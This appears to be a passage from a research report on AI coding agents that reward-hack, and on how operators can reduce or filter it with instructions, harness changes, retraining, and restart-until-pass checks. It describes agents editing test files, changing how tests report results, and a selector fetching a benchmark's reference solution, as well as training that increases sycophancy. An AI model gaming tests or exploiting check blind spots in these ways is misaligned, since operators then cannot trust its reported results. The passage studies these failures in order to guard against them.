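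In a pilot by Prasad and colleagues on a different benchmark, asking the agent to log its experiments seemed to eliminate cheating, which fell from two of three runs to none of three. *BAITBENCH* included this instruction in every run, but hacking was still common. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference either.

Naming the forbidden acts may work better. In another of their pilots, an agent given a list of specific forbidden acts, such as training on test data, did not cheat in any of four runs. Without the list, it cheated in four of five. The runs also differed in length and other settings, so this is only weak evidence.

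Operators can also change the harness without touching the weights. OpenAI reduced attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold by changing both the harness and the standing instructions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness to raise its scores. Later agents in the resulting series reward-hacked less than earlier ones on programming tasks for graphics processors, a type of task the search had not used. An agent with a human-designed harness hacked 39% of those tasks. The study doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible for the decline. In *BAITBENCH*, moving GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a shared harness changed their rates in opposite directions, each by less than five points, and neither change was statistically significant.

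Replacing the model changes the weights directly, but which model is best depends on the job. Thaman measured an exploitation rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the standard jobs and 1.2% on the harder ones, while its successor, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*. These results are compatible because the versions, jobs and definitions all differ, but for the same reason neither can be used to predict the other. Newer models can score much better than older ones, as they did in AISI's security scenarios, and *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the hacking users had reported in earlier ones. Operators should compare candidate models on their own class of jobs, from clean starts.

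Even a large improvement may leave too much risk. GPT-5.4 with the rule against invalid methods had a hack rate of 37.8%, compared with 78.9% for Opus 4.6 without the rule. At that lower rate, GPT-5.4 would still have a 91% chance of at least one hack over five different projects.

Retraining can strengthen or weaken the tendency. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model, without correct answers from humans, to give consistent answers across repeated samples or differently worded prompts. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, including reward hacking, then applied seven consistency methods and measured the misbehavior again.

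Two of the methods train the model to treat a plain prompt and one with a cue for misbehavior the same way. They lowered reward hacking by 55.2 and 48.5 percentage points on average, but raised sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's wrong answer, by 18.8 and 10.0 points.

Part of the improvement from these two methods may have come from the models losing general ability, including the ability to hack. Models trained with them scored about 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%.

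The other five methods train the model on its own outputs, and some draw several samples and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a sample with score $s$ is misaligned, and $S_{(k)}$ the highest score among $k$ samples. The chance that the chosen sample is misaligned is

$$E[\eta(S_{(k)})].$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of $k$ samples makes misbehavior more likely if high-scoring samples are more often misaligned, and this effect grows with $k$. It makes misbehavior less likely if they are less often misaligned.

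In the experiments, $\eta$ was nearly flat, so selection should have made little difference. Training on a single unselected sample did work about as well as training on the best of several, and sometimes better. With one method, using a single sample per prompt lowered hacking by 14.6 points in an 8-billion-parameter model, while selecting one of two samples raised it by 9.8 points. Africa and Mani think most of the benefit comes from a shift in output style. Across all five methods, reward hacking fell by 9.1 points on average, with large differences between runs.

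They explain the opposite results for hacking and sycophancy by how uniform each behavior is. The hacks varied greatly from one output to the next, whereas the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. Training a model's outputs to be consistent with each other would therefore weaken hacking but strengthen sycophancy. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the methods that train on the model's own outputs made reward hacking worse. That result is exploratory, with only one run per setting, but it would fit the explanation if larger models hack more consistently.

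This matters for models that learned to hack through long reinforcement learning. Africa and Mani's models learned the habit from a small set of examples, and it may have been shallow. Hacker-Opus pursued high scores across many kinds of graded task, which looks more like the uniform behavior that consistency training strengthened. Nobody has shown that consistency training would make Hacker-Opus worse, but a developer who tried it would need to remeasure the hacking rate on tasks where the model can see the grader.

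## What happens when a run is restarted until it passes a check

Operators who can't fix a task or replace the model can still discard bad runs. They run the coding agent from a clean start, check the result, and restart the agent until a run passes. The check might be a script that runs the original tests on the agent's code, or a second language model that reads the log. Restarting doesn't change how the agent behaves, only which runs the operators keep.

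### What the check lets through

Let $p$ be the chance that a run misbehaves, $t$ the share of bad runs that the check rejects, and $f$ the share of good runs that it wrongly rejects. A run can pass by being bad and escaping the check, with probability $p(1-t)$, or by being good and getting through, with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. The acceptance rate is the sum:

$$A=p(1-t)+(1-p)(1-f).$$

The bad share among accepted runs is therefore

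$$\frac{p(1-t)}{A}.$$

If the runs are independent, each one passes the check with probability $A$, so a job takes $1/A$ runs on average. A share $p$ of all runs is bad, so a job produces $p/A$ bad runs on average, including any that the check accepts. The table assumes a check that catches 90% of bad runs and rejects 5% of good ones.

| Chance that a run is bad | Runs accepted | Bad share of accepted runs | Expected runs | Expected bad runs |
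|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 0.6% | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 44% | 14% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 14% | 67% | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Measured hacking rates span most of this range, depending on the model and the task. The same check gives such different results because it acts on the odds of a bad run:

$$\frac{\text{bad}}{\text{good}}\ \text{among accepted runs}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-t}{1-f}.$$

With these values, the check divides the odds by 9.5. An agent with a 5% rate starts at odds of 1 to 19 and ends at about 1 to 180. An agent with a 95% rate starts at 19 to 1 and still ends at 2 to 1.

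More restarts don't lower these shares. Every run comes from the same distribution and goes through the same check, so a run that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that when models rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests, more computing doesn't reduce the chance that the passing program is wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) states the same acceptance formula in terms of correct and wrong candidates, and finds that success approaches a ceiling set by the check as attempts increase.

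Restarting even raises the chance of ending up with a bad run, because it gives the agent more opportunities to get one past the check. With a limit of $n$ runs, that chance is

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{A}\left[1-(1-A)^n\right].$$

If an agent misbehaves in 95% of its runs, the chance that the operators accept a misbehaving run is 9.5% when they allow one run and give up if the check rejects it. The chance rises to 44% when they allow up to seven runs.

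In practice, $p$ varies from job to job, and the operators don't know its value for a given job. The number of attempts needed to pass the check gives them evidence about it. Suppose $p$ is 5% for nine jobs in ten and 95% for the rest. A run that passes at the first attempt is bad in 1.7% of cases. This rises to 10% at the second attempt, 40% at the third and 62% at the fourth, because by then nearly all the jobs still without a passing run are those with the high $p$.

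Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They drew 200 programs per problem from each model, accepted the first one that passed the benchmark's own tests, and checked its correctness with a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries, and programs that passed on the remaining hard problems were more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

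Real checks can be much worse than the one in the table. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the checks that developers use in training, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of math problems. If a check for misbehavior had those error rates and the agent misbehaved in 60% of runs, 38% of the accepted runs would be bad. A stricter model in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With its error rates, about 5% of the accepted runs would be bad, but the operators would need 3.9 runs per job on average instead of 1.9. The wrong answers in that second test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.

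### Misbehavior that the check always misses

The formula uses one $t$ for all bad runs, as if each had the same chance of getting caught, but a check often catches some kinds of misbehavior reliably and never catches others. Suppose nine in ten of the coding agent's bad runs edit the test files. The rest instead change how the test software reports its results, as one of the trained models did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A check that compares the test files with their originals rejects all of the runs with edited files and none of the runs with changed reporting.

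The check's overall $t$ is still 0.9, so the table still applies. But every bad run it accepts contains a changed report, a kind of hack found in a tenth of the bad runs before the check.

The result is worse on a job where the agent uses only the reporting hack, because $t$ is then zero. If the agent misbehaves in 60% of runs, 61% of the accepted runs are bad. This is slightly more than with no check, because the check still rejects a few good runs.

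Repeating the same check may not help. If the results of two checks were independent, only 1% of bad runs would pass both, and the bad share at $p=0.6$ would fall from 14% to 1.6%. However, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent. A comparison of test files gives the same answer every time, so the bad share stays at 14%. Adding a different kind of check, such as running the original tests in a clean copy of the test software, would reduce the bad share much more.

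A gap like this can also affect what a model learns in training. Developers often train models on outputs that have passed a check, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with an imperfect check may learn to exploit its weaknesses. In the example, every bad run in the training data would use the one hack that the check can't detect.

### Checking before or after the action takes effect

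The expected number of bad runs matters most when the check happens after a run has acted. An agent whose runs are bad 95% of the time produces 6.7 bad runs per job on average, and the check rejects six of them. If those runs sent messages or changed a live database, rejecting them leaves the effects in place, and some can't be undone.

Operators can avoid this by checking each action before the harness executes it and resampling any action the check rejects. Suppose a run has 60 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful. Without a check, 45% of runs contain at least one harmful action. If the same check as before screens every proposed action, 0.11% of accepted actions are harmful, so about 6% of runs contain at least one.

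If the check instead examines each run after it ends, 8% of the accepted runs are bad, which is almost as good as with the earlier check. But the agent carries out an average of 0.8 bad runs per job, rather than 0.06.

This comparison assumes that the check is equally accurate at both points, which favors the early check. A check on a proposed command has less information than a check on the whole run and its results. For example, copying a file may be harmless in itself but become part of a hack twenty steps later. The early check also works poorly when the context has made misbehavior very likely. If 95% of the agent's proposals at some step are harmful, the table applies to that step, and two out of three accepted actions are harmful.

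Operators can combine the two approaches by letting the agent work in an isolated copy of the environment and releasing its output only after the run passes the check. Rejected runs then use computing time but do no damage outside the copy, as long as the isolation holds and each new run starts from a clean copy.

### Selection among proposed actions

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured whether selecting among proposed actions makes reward hacking more common. At every turn, an agent proposed four or eight actions, and a second model, the selector, picked the one it expected to make the most progress. The harness executed only that action. The researchers ran two agents, each with two selectors, four times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

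With eight proposals per turn, the pass rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for Qwen3.6-35B and from 73.3% to 76.7% for K2-Horizon-375B. A selector that rewards progress might raise the pass rate by favoring shortcuts, so the researchers had another model examine all 2,300 passing attempts. This judge, which could search the full log, the tests and the reference solution, labelled 17 attempts as reward hacks: 4 of 430 without selection (0.9%) and 13 of 1,870 with it (0.7%). No setting's rate of reward hacks differed significantly from its baseline.

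This result fits the formula. Hacks were rare among passing attempts, and selection raises the odds of a hack only if the selector favors hacks over honest actions. If it favors neither, the odds stay the same. But the counts are too small to show that these selectors favored neither. If we treat the attempts as independent, the data are compatible with selection cutting the hacking rate to a quarter or slightly more than doubling it.

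Doubling the odds of hacking would be hard to notice in an agent that hacks this rarely, because the rate would rise only from 0.9% to 1.8%. The same doubling would raise a 60% rate to 75%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a selector that favors progress is safe to use with an agent that has a strong tendency to hack.

In one case, the selector itself introduced the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the selector chose an attempt to reach the benchmark's public repository, reasoning that the source code there probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

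All 17 hacks had passed the benchmark's own tests, so operators who restarted an agent until those tests passed would have accepted every one. Three of the hacks relied on the same gap in the benchmark's memory check. The task was to fix a crash, but the submitted program quit before reaching the code that crashed, and the check did not detect this. The true number of attempted hacks may be higher, because the judge did not evaluate failed attempts. The judge is also from the same model family as one of the selectors, so it may have missed some shortcuts that this selector accepted.

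### What restarts cost in ordinary work

A restart also discards the agent's progress. Several studies have measured this loss for agents that fail at a task rather than misbehave, but their results still show what operators lose when they restart a run that a check has flagged.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive when a restart pays. Let $c$ be the chance that the current run would succeed if it continued, and $s$ the chance that a fresh run would succeed within the remaining budget. If a monitor stops a share $t$ of the runs that would fail and a share $f$ of those that would succeed, restarting the stopped runs changes the success rate by

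$$(1-c)\,t\,s-c\,f\,(1-s).$$

The first term is the share of runs that would have failed but succeed after a restart, and the second is the share that would have succeeded but fail after a restart. With $c=0.5$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the monitor is right 90% of the time. Restarts with this monitor lower the success rate by five percentage points if fresh runs never succeed, and raise it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. As with misbehavior, the result depends heavily on what the next run is likely to do.

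Jain and Vedam tested restarts on issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna worked on four hard issues where it tended to get stuck sending malformed tool calls. In one condition, the harness ended the run after three malformed calls in a row. In the other, it instead replaced the conversation with a fresh context containing the issue and a short summary of which files had changed, and left the workspace as it was. The model solved the issue in 1 of 20 attempts without the fresh context and in 0 of 20 with it.

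That difference is far too small to show that the fresh contexts did harm, but they clearly didn't make many more runs succeed, and they raised the average cost by 56.7%. The malformed calls no longer ended the runs, so the model used up the rest of its budget without solving anything. The restart didn't reset the workspace, so wrong edits made earlier may have hindered the model afterward.

The researchers also used recorded runs to calculate the effect of restarting from a clean copy after 16 model calls, compared with one attempt of up to 30 calls. Across 19 issues, restarting gave Luna no detectable advantage, changing its success rate by −0.21 percentage points (interval −4.21 to 2.53). The same rule can greatly reduce another model's success rate. On the seven issues that DeepSeek V4 Flash also attempted, it cut that model's rate from 69% to 26%, because many of its solutions came after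 the sixteenth call.

Restarting can work better when the new run has access to some of the old work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a small monitor stopped runs that seemed likely to fail on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the issues without restarts and 66.8% when it restarted from scratch. It solved 71.8% when the new run could inspect the stopped run's code edits and choose whether to apply them. The new run received none of the old conversation, because the researchers had noticed that long summaries led new runs to repeat the old run's mistakes.

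This approach is riskier after misbehavior. The edits that Wang and colleagues carried over could include changes to any file that existed at the start of the task, which in the coding agent's case would include the edited test. Operators would have to remove such changes before offering the rest to a new run.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of reset in long data-analysis sessions, using only GPT-5.4 for this test. The researchers cleared the code environment once, deleting variables and intermediate results, but kept the conversation. The reset helped slightly in sessions where the model would otherwise have answered few or a moderate number of the later questions correctly, and clearly hurt in sessions where it would have answered most of them correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset removes accumulated errors when a session has gone wrong,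 but removes useful results when it has gone well.

The explanation is plausible, but chance would produce some of this pattern. The researchers sorted sessions by their score without a reset and then measured the change from that same score. A session that scored high partly by luck would tend to score lower the second time even if the reset had no effect.

### When to restart and when to stop

Suppose an accepted good run is worth $B$ and a bad run that does harm costs $L$. If rejected runs do no damage, because the check comes before anything takes effect, another run is worth its risk when

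$$(1-p)(1-f)\,B>p\,(1-t)\,L.$$

If every bad run does its damage before the check sees it, the check no longer reduces the harm, and the condition becomes

$$(1-p)(1-f)\,B>p\,L.$$

With the check from the table, if a harmful run does five times as much damage as a good run is worth, operators should restart only if $p$ is below 66% when rejected runs are harmless, or below 16% when they are not. These limits ignore the price of the run itself, and both are lower if the damage is greater. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, when the loss from a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the loss was large enough, it was best not to let the model try at all.

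The operators have to estimate $p$ for the current job, and each bad run should raise their estimate. The beta model gives a rough guide. If an agent's rate averages 10% but varies greatly between jobs ($a=0.1$, $b=0.9$), its expected rate on this job is 55% after one bad run and 70% after two. With a check that comes too late to prevent harm, the operators should stop after the first bad run. With an early check, they can restart once and should stop after the second bad run. If the agent's rate also averages 10% but is nearly the same on every job ($a=10$, $b=90$), the estimate is still only 12% after two bad runs, and restarting remains reasonable with either kind of check.

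Someone should read the log before counting a rejection as a bad run. If 5% of an agent's runs are bad, about half of the rejections are false alarms, but if 95% are bad, almost none are. Several rejections in a row suggest a high rate of bad runs even before anyone reads the logs, because this check would reject three successive runs less than 0.1% of the time at a 5% rate and 63% of the time at a 95% rate.

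Under the resulting rule, operators restart a run when the estimated rate is below the limit and the environment is clean. They stop when the estimate exceeds the limit or the check has rejected three runs in a row, and should then investigate the cause instead of starting more runs.

Anyone who restarts runs until one passes a check should keep every rejected run, along with the reason for rejecting it and the state of the environment. An accepted run looks the same whether it took one attempt or twenty, but after twenty attempts it is much more likely to be bad. Discarding the failures would make an agent that misbehaves most of the time look reliable.

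Rejections can also reveal the agent's average rate across jobs. Rearranging the acceptance formula gives

$$p=\frac{(1-f)-A}{t-f}.$$

If the check rejects 18 of the first runs on 100 different jobs, $A$ is 0.82 and the estimated rate is $0.13/0.85$, or about 15%, plus or minus roughly nine points. The calculation should use only the first run of each job, because jobs with high rates are restarted more often and would otherwise be counted several times. The estimate also depends on $t$ and $f$ being right. It leaves out any kind of misbehavior that the check never catches, so operators have to look for that in a random sample of the runs that passed.
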